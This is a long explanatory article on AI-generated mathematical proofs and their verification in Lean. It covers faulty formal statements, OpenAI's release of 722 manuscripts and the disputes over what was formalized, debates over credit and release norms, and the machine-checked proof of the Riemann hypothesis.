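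The algebra is trivial, but the remark is meaningful only if N exists. If the equation is x² = n, then N is 2, because 0 and 1 are squares and 2 is not. If it is x + y = n, then x = n and y = 0 is always a solution, so neither N nor r exists. A faithful translator would have to refuse to translate the remark. Bastounis and colleagues show that Lean can accept a translation anyway, because its usual function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. This makes r equal to 1, and the algebra is then valid.

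A translator that gets every such sentence right must be able to decide whether N exists for any given equation. This is related to the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this question in every case. Mathematicians later found how to turn any program into an equation with nine unknowns that has a solution for n exactly when the program stops on input n. For that equation, N therefore exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.

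Even a magic device that answered every halting question could not always determine whether a program stops on every input. Someone could use it to test the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and would eventually find one on which the program runs forever, if it exists. But if the program stops on every input, the search never ends. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other method works either. They then add further layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of N, and each layer makes the question harder, without end. By "any computational problem" they mean any problem at a fixed level of this hierarchy.

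The theorem is sound, but it applies only to a translator that must handle every possible sentence correctly and may never answer "I can't tell". Human translators can't do that either, yet mathematicians can still read textbooks, because authors normally show that a number exists before they use it. A translator can require the same. Lean has another function for the smallest number with a given property, `Nat.find`, which requires a proof that such a number exists. Lean handles the halting problem in the same way. It lets people reason about a recursive function as an ordinary definition only if there is a proof that the function stops, so it doesn't have to predict whether an arbitrary function will stop.

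The theorem also does not explain the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof, because undecidability did not prevent a proof with four derivatives. GPT-6 Astra wrote a different proof, and the process did not require it to follow the paper.

### How a formal statement misses its target

A proof that departs from the paper still proves a definite result, but if the statement is faulty, the theorem itself may be worthless. The repository *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* contains formal statements of all seven problems and an unusually frank record of what was wrong with them.

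**Contradictory assumptions.** Until September 2026, the repository's definition of a quantum field theory for the Yang–Mills problem included a condition that contradicted itself. No theory could satisfy it, so any claim about all such theories would have been true, as with the prime equal to 4 described earlier.

**Conventions for meaningless expressions.** In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero, so users don't have to prove that a denominator is non-zero every time they write a fraction. On paper, a/b + b/a = 0 has no real solution, because it would require a² + b² = 0 with neither number zero. In Lean, a = 0 and b = 5 is a solution, since 0/5 and 5/0 are both 0. Every kernel would accept a proof that such numbers exist.

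NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a short certificate lets a computer confirm a "yes" quickly. An error in how the repository encoded certificates made its definition of NP include every problem, even those that no computer can solve. Since P contains only problems that computers can solve quickly, P ≠ NP would have followed almost immediately.

Stating the Navier–Stokes problem as "A or B or C or D", which seems a natural way to pose it to an AI system, makes it provable without any fluid dynamics. If A is false, some smooth starting flow with no force leads to a breakdown, and this is a case of C with the force set to zero. "A or C" is therefore true however fluids behave, and the repository contains such a proof. Its maintainers removed the combined statement in June, found that it had returned in July, and removed it again in September.

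Prose can also be ambiguous without anyone noticing. Ma (2026), in *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements*, lists six formal readings of an ordinary integral from a to b. If a is 2, b is 1 and the function is always 1, the reading that accounts for direction gives −1. The reading that integrates over the set of numbers from a up to b gives 0, because that set is empty when a is greater than b.

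### Reading 10,000 lines to learn what a theorem says

The Hodge conjecture shows how much work it can take to check a statement. It concerns shapes defined by polynomial equations. Geometers attach objects called cohomology classes to such a shape, and each smaller shape inside it that is also defined by polynomials has a corresponding class. The conjecture is that all classes of a certain kind are combinations of the classes that come from these smaller shapes.

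In 2019, in the thread *The Hodge Conjecture* on the Lean community's chat, Kevin Buzzard asked how far Lean was from being able to state the conjecture. Sébastien Gouëzel answered "Quite far," since Lean had no cohomology yet. The 10,000-line attempt mentioned earlier came seven years later, as a proposed addition to Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, and it contains no proof of the conjecture. An expert reading one line a minute would need about four weeks of full-time work to find out what the statement means.

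Hardly anyone will do that, and shorter versions have failed. In the Millennium repository, Buzzard found that two conditions in the definition of a shape could hold together only if the shape had no points. The formal Hodge conjecture was therefore true only because there was nothing to test it on. The repository's September review found a second fault in the definition. The rule that assigns classes to smaller shapes could assign zero to all of them. Repairing only the first fault would have made the formal conjecture false, because combinations of zero are always zero. The maintainers now list the statement as incomplete and warn that a faithful version would be a substantial project.

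A long chain of definitions is risky even when each definition is fairly reliable. If a statement depends on 100 new definitions and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37%.

### How often statements are wrong, and how to find out

In 2026 the repository's maintainers repaired or withdrew formulations in the files for at least five of the seven problems, even though the problems are among the most carefully worded in mathematics.

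Assessments of AI-written libraries vary widely depending on who makes them. The Meta group that formalized parts of 26 textbooks reported 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote members of the Lean community who looked at some of them. Meta had listed 56% of the target statements in one book as formalized, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent wrote that in the algebraic geometry section the system had proved exactly what was already in Mathlib and failed on everything else. These complaints show that Meta's own check, which relied mainly on other AI systems, missed serious errors, but they don't give an error rate for the whole library because the readers did not take a random sample.

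AI systems seem more useful for finding specific faults than for confirming that there are none. If a model flags that a paper uses four derivatives and the code uses five, a reader can check by comparing the two lines. But a reader who is told only that a translation is faithful has to trust the model or redo the work. Bastounis and colleagues point out that translating the code back into prose has a similar weakness, because someone must still check the second translation. Even so, this method did reveal the changed matching rule in the Erdős paper described earlier.

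Lean can help check whether a formal statement matches the intended one. The Millennium repository includes tests that try to prove facts that would reveal faults in its own statements, for example that the Hodge statement is empty. Such a test should stop compiling once someone repairs the fault. Other tests prove that two separately written statements are equivalent, such as the repository's version of the Riemann hypothesis and Mathlib's. Sidharth Hariharan, who helped lead the sphere packing project, told DeDeo and Duede that testing definitions usually works but is not foolproof, and that some errors stay hidden "till you try something very bizarre or very deep".

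Breaking a proof into many small statements also helps. DeDeo and Duede compare a paper by Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao, which has 17 labelled results, with its Lean version, which has at least 910 declarations. A reader can see from each declaration what the code is about to establish, and so can compare the two arguments at many points without following the tactics in between.

The remaining option is to have experts write the statements before any AI system tries to prove them. Renaissance Philanthropy's *A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements* describes a project, led by Buzzard, to do this for recent theorems from leading journals. The project aims to produce hundreds of statements, whereas Google DeepMind's December release alone covered nearly 28,000 papers.

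## OpenAI's 722 manuscripts: more results than mathematicians can check

Two groups of mathematicians spent weeks or months on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper alone. On 6 October 2026, the day one group published its critique, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, almost all by the same internal model.

OpenAI had started training that model on 28 August. In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company announced that the model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems by 21 September. The October manuscripts fall into 372 families of results. In *OpenAI maths release*, the journalist Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but the Navier–Stokes proof took about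 10,000 agents. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

They also report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%. That comes to about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. The two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty, but outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI has not listed the problems the model failed to solve.

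The results cover most of mathematics. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 40 families in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics. One of the combinatorics papers is about colouring the plane so that no two points exactly 1 apart have the same colour. Mathematicians knew that seven colours are enough and that four are not, and the paper claims that five are not enough either. The most celebrated result is in number theory and concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which is that all the important zeros of the zeta function have real part ½. Mathematicians knew that the real parts lie between 0 and 1, but until October nobody could rule out zeros in a strip of fixed width, however narrow, along either edge of that region. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8 and therefore, by symmetry, that none has a real part below 1/8.

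### 42% or 45%?

OpenAI said that 300 "top-line results" out of 719 manuscripts (42%) had formal proofs in Lean, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge. The other three of the 722 manuscripts had been withdrawn. On the Xena Project blog, Kevin Buzzard put the figure at about 45% of all 722, but he counted every paper that came with some Lean code, whatever the code proved.

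The distinction matters because the Lean code sometimes covers less than the paper. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. His example is paper 194, which claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, without restrictions. The main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls "an impressive achievement" but which is not the conjecture. He adds that OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and he has the impression that the company published before some formalizations were finished.

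Subtracting the 38 leaves about 252 theorems. If each belongs to a different manuscript, roughly 35% of the manuscripts have their main result stated in Lean, somewhat less than either headline figure. Leech and colleagues were therefore too generous in describing the 42% as having "a complete Lean certificate".

The published labels don't settle the matter either. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), an outside review of the release, compares the labels in OpenAI's catalogue with the files in the repository. One family has 405 Lean files that the catalogue does not mention. In another, Lean code accompanies only four of nine manuscripts and covers "engineering lemmas", the review's term for supporting steps. According to the review, its counts reflect OpenAI's original labels rather than the current state of the code.

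### One sign error, three papers

OpenAI warned in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" and promised to fix them quickly. It found the first issue in less than a day, and on 7 October it withdrew three manuscripts because of one sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. One of the three concerned Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional shapes, a case of the Hodge conjecture.

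None of the withdrawn papers had Lean code. A reader can easily overlook a plus in place of a minus, but in Lean the next step would have failed.

Some of the papers also depend on others in the release. One 62-page paper asks whether an algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, if it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. The 62-page paper relies on two other new papers in the release, one about elliptic curves and one about modularity, and Leech and colleagues describe both as unconfirmed. If each of the three papers independently had a 95% chance of being right, the whole argument would have about an 86% chance of being right. A referee who checks only the 62-page paper can't tell whether the other two are right.

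OpenAI had repaired 14 more proofs by 10 October. Together with the withdrawals, that makes 17 manuscripts, or 2.4% of the release, in four days. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal for research at the frontier. But 2.4% is a minimum, since it includes only errors found by then, and readers started with the famous problems. OpenAI keeps the earlier versions public, so anyone can see what changed.

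### What outsiders have checked

Five weeks after the release, nobody knew how many of the results had been confirmed. On 12 November Buzzard wrote that people had not yet systematically run the tests behind his four questions. He had no reason to expect failures. The tests take someone's time and, in some cases, a very large computer.

Individual results have had more attention. The theorem about the zeta function is among the easiest to trust, because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. Leech and colleagues note that an outsider has also repeated the Lean check. *What the Machine Invented* assesses the formal statements of various other results and often finds them faithful, but in one family the formal statement initially covered only a symmetric special case of the theorem. The reviewers did not build the Lean files, so they assessed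 only the formal statements and trusted that the proofs compile.

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) gives some evidence of how often such statements are wrong. It describes 50 statements that specialists wrote by hand in Lean and other specialists reviewed. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then searched them for mistakes in three rounds. In 32 cases the models found nothing mathematically significant. In seven, the published Annals paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem is false. In the remaining 11, or 22%, the formal statement was wrong. The dataset paper also reports that Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection, with 3,604 statements, had needed 511 fixes for misstatements by 2 October.

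At a rate of 22%, about 55 of OpenAI's 252 statements would be wrong. The true number is probably lower, because OpenAI's statements already had formal proofs, while those in the *Annals* collection had none yet when the models examined them. A formal proof rules out that a statement is false, but not that it is too weak. The 22% may also be a poor guide because an AI system presumably wrote most of OpenAI's statements.

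Reading statements is still much quicker than reading proofs. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites Kallel and El Louadi's study of another release of AI-written results, in which the statements a person must audit were only a small fraction of the checked code.

### The release two months earlier

OpenAI had already shown how to make such an audit manageable. In the summer it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, whose ten results each solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing problem. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an accompanying file that listed twelve main results, with the exact name of each theorem in the Lean code, the file that contains it and the axioms it uses. To check the translation, readers had to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The file also gave the review status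 as "agent-reviewed", so readers knew that no human referee had yet approved anything.

Checking proofs by hand takes far more labour than comparing formal statements with the results they represent. Some 419 of the October manuscripts are not included in OpenAI's count of formalized results. If an expert needed a month for each, checking them all once would take 35 years. If the whole release had come in the summer's format, with twelve statements for every ten results, there would be about 450 statements to compare. At an hour each, that would take one person about eleven weeks. Statements that need definitions Mathlib lacks, as with the Hodge conjecture, would take longer, but even at ten hours for every statement, the work would take a few years rather than 35.

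It may have been feasible to formalize most of the rest. The *Annals* dataset reports that by 2 October Axiom's prover had produced accepted formal proofs for 40 of the dataset's 50 theorems. The comparison is only suggestive, because those were published theorems with known human proofs, while the October papers are newer and often harder to follow. Formalizing them would have delayed the release, which some of OpenAI's critics would not have wanted.

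### What the advisory group asked for

Before the release, OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. They and the company agreed instead to set up an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers and Melanie Matchett Wood, who had both commented on the unit distance proof, and the physicist Edward Witten. Some mathematicians suspected that the group was a front for OpenAI. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) replied that its members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits their public statements, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements.

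The group published its recommendations on 29 September, after receiving more than 600 replies from mathematicians. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that nobody else can use. Its remaining recommendations are for companies that continue to do so. If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated proof, they should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as with any other paper. If nobody understands the proof yet, the company should publish a good deal of supporting information.

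OpenAI acknowledged this advice in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and followed part of it a week later.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Name the model | "An internal frontier model", with no name |
| Publish the prompts | Ten at most |
| Summarize the model's reasoning for each result | Ten summaries |
| Give the time and cost of each result | An average of three hours of computing |
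| Say how many comparable problems the model failed on, and how the company chose them | About 4,000 problems tried, with no list |
| Formalize as far as possible and state clearly what is formalized | 42% of main results by OpenAI's count, with unclear labels |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own page on GitHub, while it explores alternatives |
| Fund human understanding through independent bodies | A promise to pay for workshops, conferences and special programmes |

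Leech and colleagues write that ten of the proofs came with their prompts, while Signal Desk reports that OpenAI did not publish the prompts. Either way, for more than 350 of the problems, nobody outside the company knows whether the model received only a statement of the problem or also hints from an expert. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complains that OpenAI referred to the "same procedure" for most results without explaining it, and that readers therefore can't judge whether the ability extends beyond mathematics.

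This affects what we can infer about the model from the theorems, but not whether they are true, since a proof's correctness doesn't depend on the prompt. The figure of 4,000 is still useful because it gives the results a denominator, which companies had usually left out.

### Who pays for the checking

The mathematicians who welcomed the release were often astonished by it. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers, as saying of one proof, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal". Within two days, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts, had collected dozens of short responses. Tim Santens had regarded the theorem about the zeta function as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found that the model had used one of his favourite techniques, replacing one kind of geometric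 object with another from a different field, to solve two problems he considered as far apart as could be. He called the solutions deeply creative and concluded that mathematicians should broaden their idea of what they do rather than retreat to whatever still seems uniquely human.

Jared Duker Lichtman pointed out that the model had used existing techniques in ingenious ways, which Signal Desk finds encouraging. If known methods can reach this far, people have plenty of new mathematics to explain and connect. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 families would find many new uses for them, some practical.

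Others object that OpenAI has left that understanding to everybody else. Henry Wilton, a group theorist, cares about more than a dozen of the problems on the list. He expects going through those proofs to take months, and writes that the papers "vary wildly in quality". Brendan Hassett of Brown University told The Verge that the paper he knew best made little sense on a quick reading. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He said "it would have gone straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor.

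Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the best-known results and got the answer that the paper was "a serious hallucination". This is weak evidence against the paper, because the AI graders in the Ramanujan Challenge marked down many correct proofs. But it suggests that a public chatbot is little help in deciding which of the 722 papers deserve a month of reading.

Mathematicians whose problems are on OpenAI's list can hardly ignore the papers, though one answer to these complaints is that nobody has to read them. They could spend a year on a problem that has already been solved, or build on a proof that OpenAI later withdraws. Buzzard told The Verge that they can read work that may be wrong, wait for someone else to read it or wait for a formal proof. A new body called the Association for Human Mathematics said in a statement that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done",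 which people widely mocked online. Aaronson compares it to G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught genius who sent him pages of strange identities, who had asked for them. But Hardy received only a few pages, and he could question the person who wrote them.

*Studying proof data with proof theory* identifies another problem, which remains even when every proof is correct. If an argument is opaque or full of detours, later researchers have to work out what it depends on and what it establishes, and separate the mathematics from accidents of how a machine generated it. Formalization does little to reduce this work. The unnecessary construction in the AI-written proof of Erdős Problem 12 is a small example of the problem.

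How OpenAI should have behaved is less clear than its angry critics imply. Signal Desk would have preferred fewer results at a time, with full formalization where possible. But AGMAI's first principle is that a company with significant results should release them "as soon as possible", and the group accepted that companies might publish before formalizing if waiting would cause unacceptable delays. Holding back 372 answers for a year would have left doctoral students working on problems that the company already knew were solved. The better criticism is that OpenAI didn't do two things that would have taken little effort. It could have marked exactly which theorem each Lean file proves, as it had done in the summer, and asked the model to rewrite the worst papers. AGMAI asked for both and pointed out that language models can do the rewriting.

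### Rules about authorship and credit

Mathematicians began drawing up rules for the use of AI before the large releases. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) grew out of a workshop held the year before and was published on 2 June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* reports that one of its main demands is that researchers disclose their use of AI. The London Mathematical Society's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* summarizes the declaration's concerns, which include the reliability of automatically generated results and who gets credit for them.

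The October papers have no named authors, which is a harder problem than getting mathematicians to disclose that they used a chatbot. Mathematicians traditionally expect a paper's author to understand the argument, to have verified it and to take responsibility for it. AGMAI restates this norm and recommends that a paper nobody yet understands go to a repository, with its status clearly marked, instead of to a journal. OpenAI did not submit the papers to journals. Wilton objects that this treats the profession's norms as defunct and makes the results impossible for mathematicians to digest. But if OpenAI had submitted them, editors would have had to find referees for hundreds of papers at once, when refereeing one long technical paper can already take years.

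The Harvard CMSA report, from a summit of 32 mathematicians in late October, suggests that large collaborations borrow a practice from the laboratory sciences, where a paper lists who did the investigation, the validation, the writing and so on. If the roles are not clearly separated, the authors should together understand the paper in detail and answer for its claims. The report adds that "neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces this responsibility." A Lean certificate would therefore not excuse authors who can't explain their own theorem. The summit left journal publishing as a possible subject for a later meeting.

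The report's more radical proposal is to change how mathematicians give credit, most of which has long gone to whoever proves a theorem first. Where an AI tool can produce the argument with little effort, they would instead reward the people who turn a verified AI proof into readable mathematics. A paper that uses a theorem would cite whichever account helps the reader most, even if it isn't the first proof. The report also proposes that committees value independent proofs and partial progress even when AI results overlap with them, so that a student who had solved half of a problem on OpenAI's list would still get credit for that work.

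This would give mathematicians a reason to do the checking, which currently earns them almost no professional credit. However, while a hiring committee can see from the list of open problems that a candidate has solved one, it has no comparable way to tell whether an exposition is excellent or only competent, or how much of it a language model wrote.

Attribution in the papers also needs improvement. *What the Machine Invented* found that one paper in the release credits another OpenAI manuscript with a lemma that comes from an outside paper published earlier in 2026. AGMAI had asked companies to search the literature for related ideas and cite whoever introduced them, even if a model found them independently.

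### The people starting out

Unlike established mathematicians, students with a thesis to finish usually can't spend a year explaining somebody else's theorem. Henry Bradford, writing on Proofs and Prompts, fears most for the next generation, because it takes years of work to become good enough to contribute and the reward is now uncertain. The Verge heard that the release had made some grant proposals pointless.

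The Harvard CMSA report asks universities and funding agencies to prioritize training and funding for students and early-career mathematicians. It suggests that job applications might include new kinds of evidence, such as explanatory videos, and encourages departments to arrange internships with partners outside universities. It also suggests that departments might accept research statements without future plans while the field is changing this quickly.

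## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof checked by machines before people understood it

For any number s greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the zeta function to the complex numbers, which have the form a + bi with i² = −1. The extended function has a value everywhere except at s = 1. Mathematicians call its zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on trivial because they are easy to find. Infinitely many other zeros have a real part a between 0 and 1, starting with a pair at about ½ ± 14.13i. The Riemann hypothesis is that all these non-trivial zeros have a real part of exactly ½, which puts them on one vertical line, the critical line.

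The zeros control how regularly the primes are spread. A standard formula approximates the number of primes up to x, and a zero with real part a causes an error of roughly xᵃ. About 280 trillion primes lie below 10¹⁶. If some zero had a real part of 7/8, the formula's estimate of that number could be off by roughly 100 trillion. If the Riemann hypothesis holds, the estimate is off by less than 150 million.

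Between August and November 2026, AI systems proved three major results about these zeros. Number theorists understood the first two within weeks. The third was the hypothesis itself, and mathematicians knew the proof was correct before any of them could explain it.

### Two thirds of the zeros

Long before anyone proved that all the non-trivial zeros lie on the critical line, mathematicians proved it for some of them. G. H. Hardy showed in 1914 that infinitely many do, and Norman Levinson showed in 1974 that at least a third do. By 2020 the proven proportion had risen to about 41.7%. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude raised it to 67.2%.

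Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that the run with about sixty agents mentioned earlier began when Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis itself. Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "believe in yourself". Two of the agents developed the main ideas, 13 suggested ideas to those two, 13 checked the arguments, two helped write the paper, and 30 looked for new ideas without success.

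The result builds on an argument Hugh Montgomery published in 1973. Let N be the number of zeros up to some height, with a double zero counted twice, a triple zero three times and so on. Let P be the number of ordered pairs of these zeros that coincide, including each zero paired with itself. A simple zero, meaning one that counts only once, adds 1 to both N and P. A double zero adds 2 to N and 4 to P, and a triple zero adds 3 to N and 9 to P. Each simple zero therefore adds 1 to 2N − P, each double zero adds nothing and each triple zero subtracts 3, so 2N − P can never exceed the number of simple zeros.

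Because Montgomery couldn't count the coinciding pairs directly, he gave every pair of zeros a weight, equal to 1 if they coincide and never negative. The total weight is therefore at least P. He calculated it to be about 4N/3, so at least 2N/3 of the zeros are simple. He had to assume the Riemann hypothesis, because a pair that includes a zero off the line can have a negative weight. Choosing different weights would not remove the need for this assumption because, as Lamzouri (2026) explains in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, every suitable function except a constant takes a negative value somewhere in the complex plane.

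Claude put all the zeros into one large matrix instead of requiring each pair to make a positive contribution. Each simple zero on the line adds one positive direction to the matrix, and each pair of zeros on opposite sides of the line adds one positive and one negative direction. An inequality about such matrices then gives Montgomery's two thirds without assuming anything, and a better choice of weights gives 67.25%.

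Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, verified the argument and took responsibility for it, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper. Claude also wrote a Lean version with another member of staff, and it passed comparator. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Alpöge and Furman, 2026) explains that the method doesn't reach the remaining zeros, which may well be on the critical line too. The method also works for some related functions that do have zeros off their critical lines, so it could never prove the Riemann hypothesis.

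Youness Lamzouri, who thought Claude's main mechanism "not immediately transparent", replaced the matrix with a single inequality. His paper appeared a month after Anthropic's announcement and contains new results, including that at least 88.76% of the zeros are simple or on the line. In the first paper, Alpöge and Furman give 5/12, about 41.7%, as the previous record for zeros that are both simple and on the line. By Lamzouri's account, that figure includes zeros that aren't simple, and the record for simple ones was 40.75%.

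### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI's October theorem, that no zero has a real part above 7/8, is a form of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The proof had a Lean version from the start and used techniques that some living experts had invented. Two of them, Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, worked through the proof with other number theorists. Less than two weeks after the release, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that experts had unpacked it.

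Dunn called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Radziwiłł said that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker theorem, presumably because many applications only need the error in counting primes up to x to be smaller than x by a factor of some fixed power of x. Neither man had to rely on a computer to trust the result. When a model combines familiar methods in a new way, people who know those methods can quickly understand the proof.

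### A four-page note and 17 million lines of code

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He released 175,187 Lean files containing 17,374,215 lines, and a four-page note that does not contain the proof. According to Fukui, Alpöge said he left the proof out of the note because he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument and thought it wrong to post an enormous document that nobody could read.

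Alpöge put the length of such a document at more than 250,000 pages, but admitted three days later that this was a joke. He had made the proof long because he found big numbers funny, and the real figure was about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. "I bet most is unnecessary in the end," Alpöge added.

Few people had expected a proof so soon. Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, and that Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Anthropic had written in August that it did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof, and the November argument is quite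 different from those techniques.

Its hard part is an upper bound on an error term R in a weighted count of primes. Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, obtains the bound by estimating one very large determinant from above and from below. Slightly simplified, the two estimates combine to give

A − 3L ≤ A − mR + L + 2I.

The number A is huge, but it appears on both sides and cancels, leaving mR ≤ 4L + 2I. L and I are error terms that, after scaling, grow more slowly than any positive power of x. m is the length of a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. The chain has about √x steps, so dividing by m shrinks the bound on R by a factor of about √x, which gives almost exactly the accuracy that the Riemann hypothesis predicts.

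The rest of the proof is standard analysis. A zero with a real part of 0.7, say, would make the error rise above this bound again and again as x grows, so there can be no zeros to the right of the critical line. Zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line, so there are none to the left either.

Alpöge started from Stepanov's method, which proves an analogue of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. He credits Claude with the idea of a chain of length √x, which is the step that produces the ½.

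### The day of checking

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard had published his four questions about proofs "checked in Lean". Volunteers worked through those questions for the new proof, which was larger than Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem.

The formal statement was the easiest part, because Mathlib had contained one for years. With the letters changed and the layout simplified, it is

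```
∀ z : ℂ, riemannZeta z = 0 → (¬∃ k : ℕ, z = -2 * (k + 1)) → z ≠ 1 → z.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if ζ(z) = 0 and z is neither 1 nor a trivial zero (−2, −4, −6 and so on), then the real part of z is ½. Without the condition about trivial zeros, −2 would be a counterexample.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* retells the history of the condition z ≠ 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Because Lean treats 1/0 as 0, Mathlib's construction gives (γ − log 4π)/2 there, or about −0.977, where γ is Euler's constant. An early version of the formal hypothesis left out the condition, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that its truth therefore depended on a value nobody had chosen. If that value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal hypothesis would have been false. Mathlib includes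 a proof that the value is not 0, so the condition makes no difference.

Fukui calls the people who wrote and corrected this definition the effective referees of Alpöge's theorem, although they finished years before he submitted anything. That description is fair, and the check could go so fast because nobody had to ask whether an author had chosen a convenient definition.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT went a step further and connected the theorem to inequalities that don't mention zeros at all. One of them is due to Jeffrey Lagarias, who had also written about the refereeing of the Kepler proof. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, and let H = 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that

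σ(n) ≤ H + eᴴ log H

for every positive whole number n. For n = 12 the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28 and the right side is about 28.32. A reader who doesn't trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can look at this consequence instead.

People had to run a lot of software to answer the other questions. Sutherland published his results at 22:05 UTC on the day of the release, while some checks were still running.

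| Check | Result at 22:05 UTC on 20 November |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| Recheck every file with Lean's kernel | All accepted |
| Recheck the exported proof with nanoda | Accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| Recheck the exported proof with con-leche | Accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| Recheck every file with lean4lean | All accepted, five only with a higher step limit |
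| Recheck the exported proof with Lean's kernel | Still running |

The main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them byte-for-byte identical, so nobody had altered Mathlib's definitions.

One of the checks went less smoothly than the later announcements suggest. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict, because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. A newer version of con-leche supported it. Breitner had only just created con-leche when people used it.

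Volunteers also wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. They compared it with Alpöge's theorem using comparator and a separate comparison mode of con-leche, and it matched exactly in both. By the next day dozens of people had compiled the code and produced the same exported file, which Lean's official kernel had also accepted. The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, that they had "full confidence" in the proof and that it met all four of Buzzard's criteria.

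Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, repeated the main checks on his university's servers and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they finished without errors on 21 November. The exported proof is about 62 gigabytes, and rechecking it with con-leche needs only about 50 gigabytes of memory. The machine that Anthropic lent Buzzard for Fermat's Last Theorem had ten times as much memory.

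Not every correct proof will get this much help so quickly. As Fukui notes, the kernel would have returned the same result for files from an unknown author, but dozens of people might not have lent their computers by the next morning.

### The lines that a person still has to read

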